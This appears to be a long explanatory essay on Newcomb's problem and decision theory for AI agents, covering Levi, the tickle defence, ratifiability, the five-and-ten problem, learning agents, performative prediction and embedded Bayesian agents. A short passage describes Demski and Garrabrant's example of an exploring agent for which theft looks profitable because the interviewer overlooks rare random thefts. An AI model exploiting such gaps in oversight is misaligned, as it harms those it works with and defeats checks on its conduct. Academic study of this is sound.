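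Levi's argument for the strong version uses bets. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers the voucher alone, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if it takes the voucher alone. The agent can guarantee that it wins the bet, so it should accept at any price below $100. Its betting rate is therefore 1, even if its self-model gives the act a probability of 60 per cent. If an agent's probabilities are its betting rates, this agent is certain that it will take the voucher alone, and by the weak version it has no other option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the best acts would always be the only options and a decision rule would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that options have probabilities.

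Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) criticises the argument. An agent that doubts whether it will go through with the act may sensibly refuse the bet, because at a price near $100 it can gain almost nothing and may lose what it paid. It may be willing to buy the bet and take the voucher alone, as a package, without being willing to buy the bet on its own. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls the whole package and so has no such doubt. In his view, an agent that has the doubt is treating its act as outside its control, and so is not deliberating about it.

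Levi concedes that his argument works only if probabilities are betting rates. But a self-model can also be checked against the agent's actual choices. If the purchasing agent takes the voucher alone in about 60 per cent of the cases where its self-model assigns that choice a probability of 60 per cent, the figure is a good forecast, whatever bets the agent would accept. Levi allows that agents can have such probabilities, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He is right about CDT in Newcomb's problem, since changing the probability of one-boxing changes the values of both acts by the same amount. But in Fusco's example of Hoboken and Secaucus, which act CDT recommends can depend on how confident the traveller is that she will stay.

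James Joyce, who defends CDT, agrees that an agent's beliefs about her own acts do nothing to justify an act, but thinks we need them to explain how deliberation produces one. On his view, an agent cannot reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding, and these beliefs help make themselves true.

*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), by the philosopher Alan Hájek, rejects the thesis that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. In Hájek's example, you will choose between red and white wine at dinner tonight. You may already have probabilities for what you will choose, and he sees no reason why you must lose them when you start to deliberate. Such probabilities can also be useful. For example, a program that must reserve money before it finishes comparing two offers needs to estimate which one it will buy.

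Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. If "credence" covers any estimate a system might store about its own behaviour, agents can obviously have credences about their acts. But they defend a narrower version of the thesis, based on transparency. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you answer by thinking about the weather, not by examining your mind. Similarly, if someone asks which wine you will have while you are still choosing, you answer by deciding. Vavova accepts that Hájek defeats most of the arguments he discusses, but thinks he misses the best version of the thesis and a real puzzle behind it. The puzzle is what a deliberating agent should do with evidence about its own likely behaviour. A log showing that a program nearly always leaves the rebate is good evidence that the program will leave it again, but in an ordinary purchase this gives the program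 no reason to leave it.

Levi thinks his thesis also disposes of Newcomb's problem. He takes the problem to specify the probability of each act given the forecast. EDT needs the probability of each forecast given the act, which can't be calculated without also assigning probabilities to the forecasts. Together, these probabilities determine how probable each act is. For example, if 90 per cent of each kind of forecast come true and the forecast "one box" has a probability of 0.9, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Levi thinks a deliberating agent should not use such a probability.

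Levi's objection does not apply when R is the probability of a correct forecast given the act, which the supplier can measure directly from its log. Levi accepts decision theories that use the probability of an outcome given the act, so he has no reason to reject EDT's calculation. CDT does not need a probability for the act either, because it ranks two-boxing higher at every value of q. The two rules therefore give different answers even if Levi is right about deliberation.

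### The tickle defence

In Newcomb's problem, evidence about what the agent will do is also evidence about whether the money is in the opaque box. Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge already has all of this evidence before it acts, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains the argument with a causal graph. The forecast and the act are correlated but do not influence each other, so they must have a common cause. That cause can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. If the agent knows these, its act gives it no further evidence about the common cause, and therefore none about the forecast.

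Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that a smoker with the cancer gene might notice. It takes the usual answer about Fred, who already knows how much he wants to smoke, and applies it to Newcomb's boxes.

Suppose that 500 agents are inclined to take one box and 500 are inclined to take both. The predictor correctly identifies each agent's inclination and predicts that the agent will follow it. The agents follow their inclinations 90 per cent of the time.

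| Inclination | Forecast | Agents that one-box | Agents that two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards one box | "one box" | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $1,001,000 |
| Towards both boxes | "two boxes" | 50 get $0 | 450 get $1,000 |

The forecast is right for 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers, so R = 0.9. An agent that cannot detect its inclination has to average over both rows, so EDT gives the usual values of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. An agent that can detect its inclination knows which row it is in. If it is inclined towards one box, the opaque box contains the million whichever act it performs. If it is inclined towards both, the opaque box is empty. EDT recommends two-boxing in either case, because two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

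Neal objects that Eells also assumes every participant is rational. Perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill. Neal expects that much of a real predictor's skill would come from working out which decision method, good or bad, each participant will use.

The defence also requires a very high degree of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is inclined towards one box. If it takes one box, this probability rises to 0.999. If it takes both, the probability falls to 0.917, because most agents that take both boxes have the other inclination. EDT still recommends one box, since it values one-boxing at about $999,000 and two-boxing at about $918,000. The million is a thousand times the sure payment, so a difference of more than 0.001 in the probability of receiving it outweighs the extra $1,000. With these payoffs,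 EDT switches to two-boxing only when the agent's doubt about its inclination falls below about 1 in 9,000. Spohn's formal version of Eells's condition gives the agent's knowledge of its own state a probability of exactly 1.

The defence fails if the predictor uses something the agent cannot see. For example, the program might leave the rebate more often when an offer mentions free delivery, and the supplier's model might include this pattern while the program's self-model does not. The program's act is then its best evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The defence also fails, even if the agent knows its own inclination, when the predictor can tell which agents will act against theirs. An agent inclined towards one box that takes both would then learn that the predictor had probably expected this.

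A person who feels a strong pull towards one box may know more about her choice than any predictor that uses her height and education, but less than a predictor that scans her brain. Language models may well know less about their own choices than an outside predictor does. In one experiment, an outside analyst predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did from the same histories.

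### Ratifiable choices

EDT can also recommend two-boxing if it requires choices to be ratifiable, a condition proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Dorst notes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that more sophisticated versions of EDT often add this requirement. To test an act, the agent supposes that it has made a final decision to perform it, works out how probable each forecast is given that decision, and compares all the acts using those probabilities. The choice is ratifiable if the act it decided on still comes out best.

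This comparison assumes that an agent can decide one thing and do another. For example, the purchasing agent may decide to take only the voucher, but a fault in its ordering module makes it order both. If the supplier predicts the decision with 0.9 accuracy but cannot foresee the fault, the values are as follows.

| Final decision | Probability of the forecast "one box" | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Ratifiable? |
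|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Two-box | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | Yes |

An agent that has decided to one-box expects the million to be there, so it would gain by taking the $1,000 as well. If it has decided to two-box, it expects the opaque box to be empty and would lose by leaving the $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and EDT agrees with CDT if it requires choices to be ratifiable.

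The result reverses if the predictor can foresee faults. Suppose the forecast matches the order sent nine times in ten, even when the order differs from the decision. The agent then values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, whichever it has decided to do, so one-boxing becomes the only ratifiable choice. The supplier's model is more like a predictor that cannot foresee faults, because the log can be used to estimate how often the ordering module fails but not to predict a random fault on Tuesday.

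A one-boxer can object that requiring a ratifiable choice lowers the agent's expected payoff. Under EDT, an agent that decides to one-box expects $900,000, and an agent that makes the ratifiable choice expects $101,000. It seems odd to reject the first decision because it would look $1,000 worse than an alternative once made. A two-boxer will answer that this $1,000 is the only part of the payoff the agent can still affect. Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times, according to Spohn.

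Ratifiability does not always single out one act. For Fusco's traveller, both staying in Hoboken and going to Secaucus are ratifiable, because the predictor leaves the money wherever she expects the traveller to be. If the predictor instead left it only where she did not expect the traveller, neither choice would be ratifiable, because once the traveller was sure of making either choice, she would prefer the other.

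### The five-and-ten problem

In Jeffrey's test, the agent only supposes that it is certain of its act. If it actually is certain, the alternative may have no defined value in EDT. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is the probability of both divided by the probability of two-boxing. If the self-model assigns two-boxing a probability of zero, this is zero divided by zero. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore states Jeffrey's formula only for propositions with probability above zero.

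Demski and Garrabrant point out that this certainty is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An ideal reasoner that knows its own code and inputs therefore already knows what it will do. Under Levi's weak thesis, the agent must not rule out any of its options, but the thesis doesn't include a way for an agent that can read its own code to meet this requirement.

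The five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant's case of an agent that looks for proofs about taking $5 or $10, shows that the difficulty does not depend on a predictor. The agent follows a simple program:

1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
2. If the search finds such a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

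This may not be safe, even though taking the $10 really would bring $10. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". A long enough search finds the proof, so the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true.

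The agent can prove this last fact about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious". The agent makes no logical error, and thinking for longer does not help.

It may help to have the agent search for proofs about both options, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. In this simple case, it soon proves that the $10 note is worth $10. But in a world that is harder to predict, the spurious proof can be shorter than the correct one.

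Making the agent slightly unsure of its act doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore considers the right-hand path terrible. Because the probability of going right is above zero, EDT can give that act a value, but the value reflects the damage rather than the path. People also make absurd predictions about acts they know they won't perform, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". These predictions do them no harm, because they are already taking the $10.

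A more promising repair is to have the agent occasionally try each act at random, which computer scientists call epsilon-exploration. In one version, the agent takes a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Every act then has a positive probability, and if the agent faces similar choices often enough, it can learn from experience what each act leads to. The agent must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore, because it could then treat the exploratory cases as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

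An agent that explores at random learns what happens when it performs an act unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it performs the act regularly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and rejects anyone who would steal. The interviewer may not notice a theft that results from a rare random draw, or may consider it too isolated to matter, so stealing looks profitable during exploration, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

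The purchasing agent could be misled in the same way. Suppose it usually leaves the rebate but takes it at random in 1 case in 100. The supplier's model cannot predict the random draw, so it will usually have forecast "one box", and the exploratory purchases will usually earn $1,001,000. The agent would not earn this much if it always took both, but a two-boxer will say the figure is still right for Tuesday, when the voucher is already sealed. Exploration gives the agent a sensible estimate for an act it never otherwise performs, but the estimate favours two-boxing because the forecast does not depend on the random draw.

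### Spohn's argument that the decision comes first

Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but in his 2012 paper he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He starts from a different puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment does not depend on whether you drink. By noon the scanner will have given its result, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this tonight, it seems you cannot form the intention.

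Spohn answers that most decision theorists fail to distinguish the decision from the act. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking the next day. You should then compare decisions by their effects, which is entirely causal reasoning. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is a good bargain. Spohn adds that being decided means refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

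Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. In Eells's graph, some earlier factor influences the forecast directly and the act through the decision, but the decision does not influence the forecast. In Spohn's graph, the decision influences both the forecast and the act. If deciding to one-box makes a forecast of one-boxing likely, CDT recommends deciding to one-box. Leaving the decision out of the graph seems to require an arrow running backward from the act to the forecast, but Spohn says this arrow is only what remains of their common cause, the decision.

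Spohn compares this with a third version of the smoking story, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. A rational person who knew this would try not to have the desire. He also keeps much of his earlier thesis about self-prediction. The larger graph contains probabilities for the agent's own act, but the simpler graph that guides the choice does not.

In the toxin puzzle the agent must decide early, whereas many players of Newcomb's game hear the rules only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn replies that such a player may have been "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if you never considered the question. Spohn admits that this reply may be the weak part of his account.

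Neal's objection that people can reconsider applies to this part, and Spohn's own definition strengthens it. If being decided means not even thinking about reconsidering, then a player who is seriously weighing both arguments in front of the boxes does not seem to have decided yet. Spohn can say that she is only discovering what she had already decided, but he then needs a way to distinguish discovering a decision from making one.

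For the purchasing agent, Spohn's graph is correct if "decision" means the policy that produced the log, but not if it means the result of Tuesday's comparison. Two-boxers already accept that a one-boxing policy is worth installing early, so his argument does not change their answer about Tuesday. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

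### People who believe that an AI has forecast their choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, of how people respond to a supposed forecast of their own behaviour. In the main task, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the forecast was "one box" and nothing if it was "two boxes". The researchers told participants that an AI system had already made its forecast, but gave no information about its accuracy.

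No AI predicted anything. In Study 1, for instance, the software used the forecast "one box" for everyone. The studies therefore measure how people act when they believe a machine has forecast their choice, and they provide no evidence about how well a machine could forecast it.

Study 1 compared the supposed AI, shown as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor, with a random picker wheel. Study 2 used an AI or a random generator, and half of the participants interacted with the system first. For those in the AI group, this meant answering eight rounds of questions from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was instructed to finish by claiming to know what they would do. Study 3 replaced the boxes with three imagined situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a forecast of whether you will interview elsewhere, and you must now accept or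 decline another interview.

| Task | Participants in the study | One-boxing without a supposed forecast | One-boxing with a supposed AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2, boxes, no interaction | 601 (both rows) | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, boxes, after interaction | 601 (both rows) | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3, imagined situations | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

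Across Studies 1 and 2, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the supposed AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Talking to the chatbot made no significant difference. In Study 3, a human expert's forecast had a somewhat larger effect than the AI's, with 36.6 per cent choosing the equivalent of one box.

Belief in a fixed future does not seem to explain these choices. Naito and Shirado found no association between one-boxing and beliefs about free will or determinism. One-boxing was more common among people who knew more about AI and among those more willing to take risks.

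It is less clear that the one-boxers were following EDT. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor's accuracy, R, is above two thirds. In Study 2, participants in the AI groups estimated R at about 62 or 63 per cent on average. At R = 0.62, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so EDT would recommend both boxes to someone with the average belief. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates.

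Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in what they call internal coherence, the tendency to act as they expect themselves to act. Someone who thinks the AI has forecast the act she anticipates, and expects to follow through, will see her act and the forecast as linked. In their statistical model, this tendency had a weight of 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups. They put the probability that the true weight was higher in the AI groups at 82.6 per cent, which they acknowledge is short of the usual 95 per cent.

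A few one-boxers seem to have made a simpler mistake. They said they expected the AI to predict "two boxes", so they did the opposite and took only Box B. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing.

Naito and Shirado report that the shift towards one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. The lower figure assumes that the predictor always forecasts "one box" and the higher that it always forecasts "two boxes", so neither describes a predictor with any skill. If the predictor's accuracy, R, had been 0.9, one-boxers would have earned $2.70 on average and two-boxers $1.30.

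In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned the forecast and the result after each round. The forecast was always "one box" for about half of them and always "two boxes" for the rest. One-boxing stayed stable in the first group but fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round in the second. Although the forecasts never changed, the share that matched the players' choices rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds.

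Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in the second group Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had an obvious reason to switch. More surprisingly, 30.6 per cent were still one-boxing in the fifth round, twice the rate with the random generator in Study 2, although participants there played only once. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed close to 57.6 per cent throughout, below the two thirds needed for one-boxing to be the better choice under EDT.

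## Agents that learn by trial or by modelling themselves

Naito and Shirado gave some of their players five rounds to learn from, while a purchasing program can learn from thousands of orders. The program may start with no decision rule, only a tendency to repeat whatever has been rewarded. Whether it learns to take one box or both depends largely on whether it evaluates single acts or whole policies.

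### The value of an act and the value of a policy

Suppose the supplier knows p, the program's probability of leaving the rebate, but cannot foresee the random draw that settles each order. It fills the voucher with probability p. A supplier that samples its own copy of a language model is in this position. As long as p stays the same, the average payoff of each act, called its *action value*, is

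one-boxing: $1,000,000 × p

two-boxing: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

The value of the policy is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the program performs each act. It comes to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p).

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Action value of one-boxing | Action value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
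| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing has the higher action value in every row, by $1,000. The policy's value is nevertheless greatest at p = 1.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives payoffs and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A *value-based* learner estimates the action values and favours the act with the higher estimate. At p = 0.5, its estimate for two-boxing is $1,000 higher, so it lowers p. The supplier then fills fewer vouchers and both estimates fall, but the gap remains, so the program lowers p again. If it keeps adjusting smoothly, it ends at p = 0 and earns $1,000 per deal.

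A program that compares whole policies could run one long series of deals at p = 0.5 and another at p = 0.6, with the supplier responding to each. It would earn an average of $500,500 in the first series and $600,400 in the second, so it would raise p. Further comparisons would take it to p = 1.

The two learners follow different parts of the same slope. The policy's value changes with p at a rate of $999,000, the sum of −$1,000 and $1,000,000. The −$1,000 is the effect of moving probability from two-boxing to one-boxing while the chance of a full voucher stays fixed. The $1,000,000 comes from the supplier's response, which a method that adjusts the policy directly can still miss. Many such methods reinforce acts that did better than average under the current policy, as Kimi's training did, so they too drift towards two-boxing.

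Like the policy search, CDT recommends installing p = 1 before the supplier reads the policy. Once the voucher is sealed, CDT recommends two-boxing, and so does EDT if the program has access to p.

The result changes if the supplier can foresee the draw, for instance because it knows the seed of the program's random number generator. If the forecast then matches each order nine times in ten, one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000, so the same value-based learner will come to one-box. It averages the payoffs that followed each act, without testing whether the act caused them. This may explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where ordinary reinforcement learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned the act with the higher expected utility.

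### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study the harder case, where payoffs depend on the policy as well as on the act. They call this a Newcomblike decision process. In one of their examples, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Careful days bring fewer accidents, which seems worth the lost time. But if all cars of that type always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them. Their journeys then take much longer than the random trial suggested, and they lose some of the safety benefit.

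In their main theorem, Bell and colleagues prove that a learner meeting two conditions can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all among the best available given that policy. First, in the long run, the learner must almost always pick an act with the highest estimated value. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. Common value-based methods meet the second condition if they try every act infinitely often, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face payoffs that change continuously with the policy.

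Newcomb's problem illustrates the proof. Suppose the program's policy converged to one-boxing. The vouchers would almost always be full, and occasional experiments would show that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The program would then have to favour two-boxing, so its policy would not have converged to one-boxing. The only ratifiable policy here is two-boxing, which is the worst policy in the table.

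Such a learner can still one-box most of the time without contradicting the theorem. One example is a program that averages all of each act's past payoffs, takes the act with the higher average, and experiments more and more rarely. If it starts by one-boxing almost always, its experiments with two-boxing pay $1,001,000, ignoring the rare empty voucher. Once the average for two-boxing passes $1,000,000, the program switches. The supplier reads the new policy and leaves the voucher empty, so the program gets $1,000. That payoff lowers the average for two-boxing, and the program returns to one-boxing. Offsetting one $1,000 payoff takes about 999 experiments that pay $1,001,000, so the program one-boxes nearly all the time, although its policy never converges.

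Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow for this. Bell and colleagues show that if a learner nearly always takes its top-rated act, and the proportion of the time it takes each act converges, then all the acts with a positive long-run share must yield the same reward when the learner is certain to take them. In Newcomb's problem, certain one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and certain two-boxing pays $1,000. The shares therefore cannot settle at half and half, but the share of two-boxing can shrink towards zero while the program keeps returning to it.

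A program that stops experimenting can also get stuck on one-boxing. The theorem then guarantees only the weaker condition that all the acts the policy takes are equally good, which any policy that always does the same thing meets. A program that has never taken the rebate may keep leaving it just because it has a poor estimate of what taking it would pay.

Every Newcomblike decision process with continuous payoffs has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for you there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A program that takes the act it rates highest, except in rare experiments, cannot converge to this policy.

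A *softmax* learner can mix, because it chooses acts with probabilities that rise with their estimated values. A setting called the temperature controls how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 rather than 0, and escaping him is worth 10. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners almost surely never converge, because a learner with any policy close to the only ratifiable one moves away from it.

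In another test by Bell and colleagues, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner did. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners swung between the three moves in ever longer cycles, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that the cycling never ends.

Even a learner that does converge may do badly. When it plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, so that neither could gain by changing policy alone. For example, if two copies earn 2 each when both choose *a*, 1 each when both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, they can settle on *b*. In the twins' game, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

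A two-boxer may welcome these results because the value-based learner comes to choose, through experience, the act that CDT recommends, but a one-boxer will point out that the learner then gets only $1,000. Bell and colleagues take no position on whether rational choices must be ratifiable. They treat the results as a warning about ordinary learning methods, which they think do not always behave desirably in such environments.

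### An agent that compares policies

Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff among those they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also compares policies, but judges each by its worst case.

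Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. It separates ordinary uncertainty, which the agent can express in probabilities, from *Knightian* uncertainty, where it has no basis for choosing probabilities. The agent holds a set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a payoff function f the value

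λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

The agent calculates each policy's value under every evaluator and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their expected payoff to the offset instead of discarding it, so its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. With a single evaluator, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents' results were identical in four test problems.

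For the Newcomb test, the clear box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, and forecast "one box" with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)

At R = 1 this probability is p, and at R = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. The policy's average payoff is $10 times this probability, plus $1 × (1 − p). This average rises with p when 10 × (2R − 1) exceeds 1, that is, when R > 0.55. At R = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when R was above 0.55, two-boxed when R was below it, and earned the highest average payoff available.

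Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy instead of having it learn them, so the test checks only that the program finds the maximum of a known formula. Pessimism did not affect the result, because these inputs left the agent nothing to be pessimistic about. EDT gives the same threshold of 0.55 for these payoffs, so the test cannot distinguish it from the agent, although Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and that EDT misunderstands the causal structure. CDT would also choose the same policy, because the program fixes the policy before the simulated predictor reads it.

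Worst-case reasoning does not always favour one-boxing. Suppose the agent knew only that R lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always one-boxing would guarantee only $5, and always two-boxing only $2. The agent would guarantee $5.50 by choosing each act with probability one half, because the two forecasts are then equally likely whatever the value of R. If it knew that R was at least 0.6, it would one-box and guarantee $6.

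Pessimism helped in a different experiment, where the agent repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also sometimes gave a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent had the same median shortfall if it started with the correct belief about how many worlds were risky, but 609.6 if it started out believing that only 1 per cent were. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, against 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next except what it has learned.

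### When today's order trains tomorrow's model

In the original purchasing case, the supplier would never train on Tuesday's choice or deal with the program again, so the program could not protect later vouchers by leaving the rebate. Suppose instead that they deal every week and the supplier updates its model from the latest orders. Taking the rebate today can then make a later voucher empty through ordinary causation.

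Suppose the supplier fills each voucher with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing among the last 10,000 orders. Taking the rebate once lowers that share by 1/10,000 for each of the next 10,000 deals, which costs the agent an average of $100 per deal. The $1,000 rebate therefore eventually costs $1,000,000. If only m deals remain after today's, the loss is $100 × m, so CDT recommends leaving the rebate as long as more than ten deals remain and taking it after that. The plan to take the rebate in the last deals does not undermine cooperation in earlier ones, as it can between two strategic players, because this supplier only counts past orders.

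The reason to leave the rebate is weaker when the supplier forecasts whichever act is more common in the log. A single order then matters only if the two acts are almost equally common, and the program can take the rebate on nearly half of its orders without emptying a voucher. A value-based learner may also not respond to this reason at all if it credits each order only with that day's payoff. To do so, it has to count later payoffs and track the state of the supplier's log. The problem then becomes an ordinary one in which acts affect future states, and standard methods can learn to leave the rebate.

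None of this persuades a two-boxer to one-box in the single-shot problem. She can leave the rebate every week for the sake of later vouchers and still take it in the last deal. But the repeated case may explain some of the appeal of one-boxing, since people and programs that others can observe usually face later deals.

Retraining also affects the supplier. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study forecasts that change what they forecast. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The hidden forecast can't influence the program's order on Tuesday. But over many deals the forecasts determine which vouchers are full, and a program that learns from its payoffs may behave differently as a result. If it does, the supplier's model has helped to produce the data for its successor.

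Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other parameters would fit the data it produces better, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it produces is as low as any model can achieve on its own data. These conditions differ because switching to another model also changes the data.

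One of their examples, restated for the supplier, shows the difference. For one kind of offer, the model forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.5 + θ, and the program then one-boxes with probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 × θ. For another kind of offer, both probabilities differ from 0.5 by the same amounts in the opposite direction. If the supplier starts with θ = 0 and keeps retraining, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches 2/9. The stable model forecasts one-boxing with probability 72.2 per cent for the first kind of offer, which matches the true probability. The optimal model has θ = 0.25. It forecasts 75 per cent when the true probability is 72.5 per cent, but its average squared error is slightly lower because it makes the program's behaviour a little more predictable.

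Retraining does not always converge. In another example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as a supplier would if it kept revising a printed forecast for the defiant program. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the idea of stability to neural networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters.

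A program that compares two payoffs and switches abruptly between acts may not respond smoothly enough for the guarantee. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about smoothness instead of modelling what the agents want. Stability also doesn't mean that the program is doing well. If the program always takes both boxes and the model always forecasts "two boxes", retraining changes nothing and every forecast is right, but the program earns only $1,000 a week.

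### A joint model of the agent and its world

The learners described so far store estimates of payoffs. A more ambitious design is an agent that predicts everything it will observe, including its own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues develop a theory of such agents, which they call embedded Bayesian agents, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, with probabilities both for what the agent will do and for what it will then observe. The agent gives every universe a starting weight and repeats three steps:

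1. For each available act, it works out what it should expect to observe *given that it performs that act*, and chooses the act with the best expected future.
2. It performs the act and gives more weight to the universes in which that act was more probable.
3. It observes the result and adjusts the weights again in the same way.

An ordinary Bayesian agent skips the second step, because its own act is no evidence about which environment it is in. An embedded agent's act can be evidence about the rest of the universe, including what other agents are doing, so its choices follow EDT.

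An embedded agent might give equal weight to two universes. In universe A, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9 and the voucher is full with probability 0.9. In universe B, both probabilities are 0.1. Within each universe, the act and the voucher are independent. The agent is in the same position as the language model that did not know whether its p was 0.9 or 0.1, and it one-boxes for the same reason.

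As the agent becomes surer that it is in A, its act provides less evidence, until EDT recommends taking both boxes. But an agent that takes both boxes for this reason behaves unlike the agent described in either A or B, so neither hypothesis includes the agent doing the reasoning.

Meulemans and colleagues exclude this situation in their main results by assuming a *grain of truth*, which means that the true universe, including the agent and how it chooses, is among the hypotheses and has positive weight. They also assume a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the agent's model gives every act a positive probability after every history. This keeps EDT's probabilities defined, although the five-and-ten problem shows that a defined value need not be sensible. Under both assumptions, the agent's predictions of its own acts and observations almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

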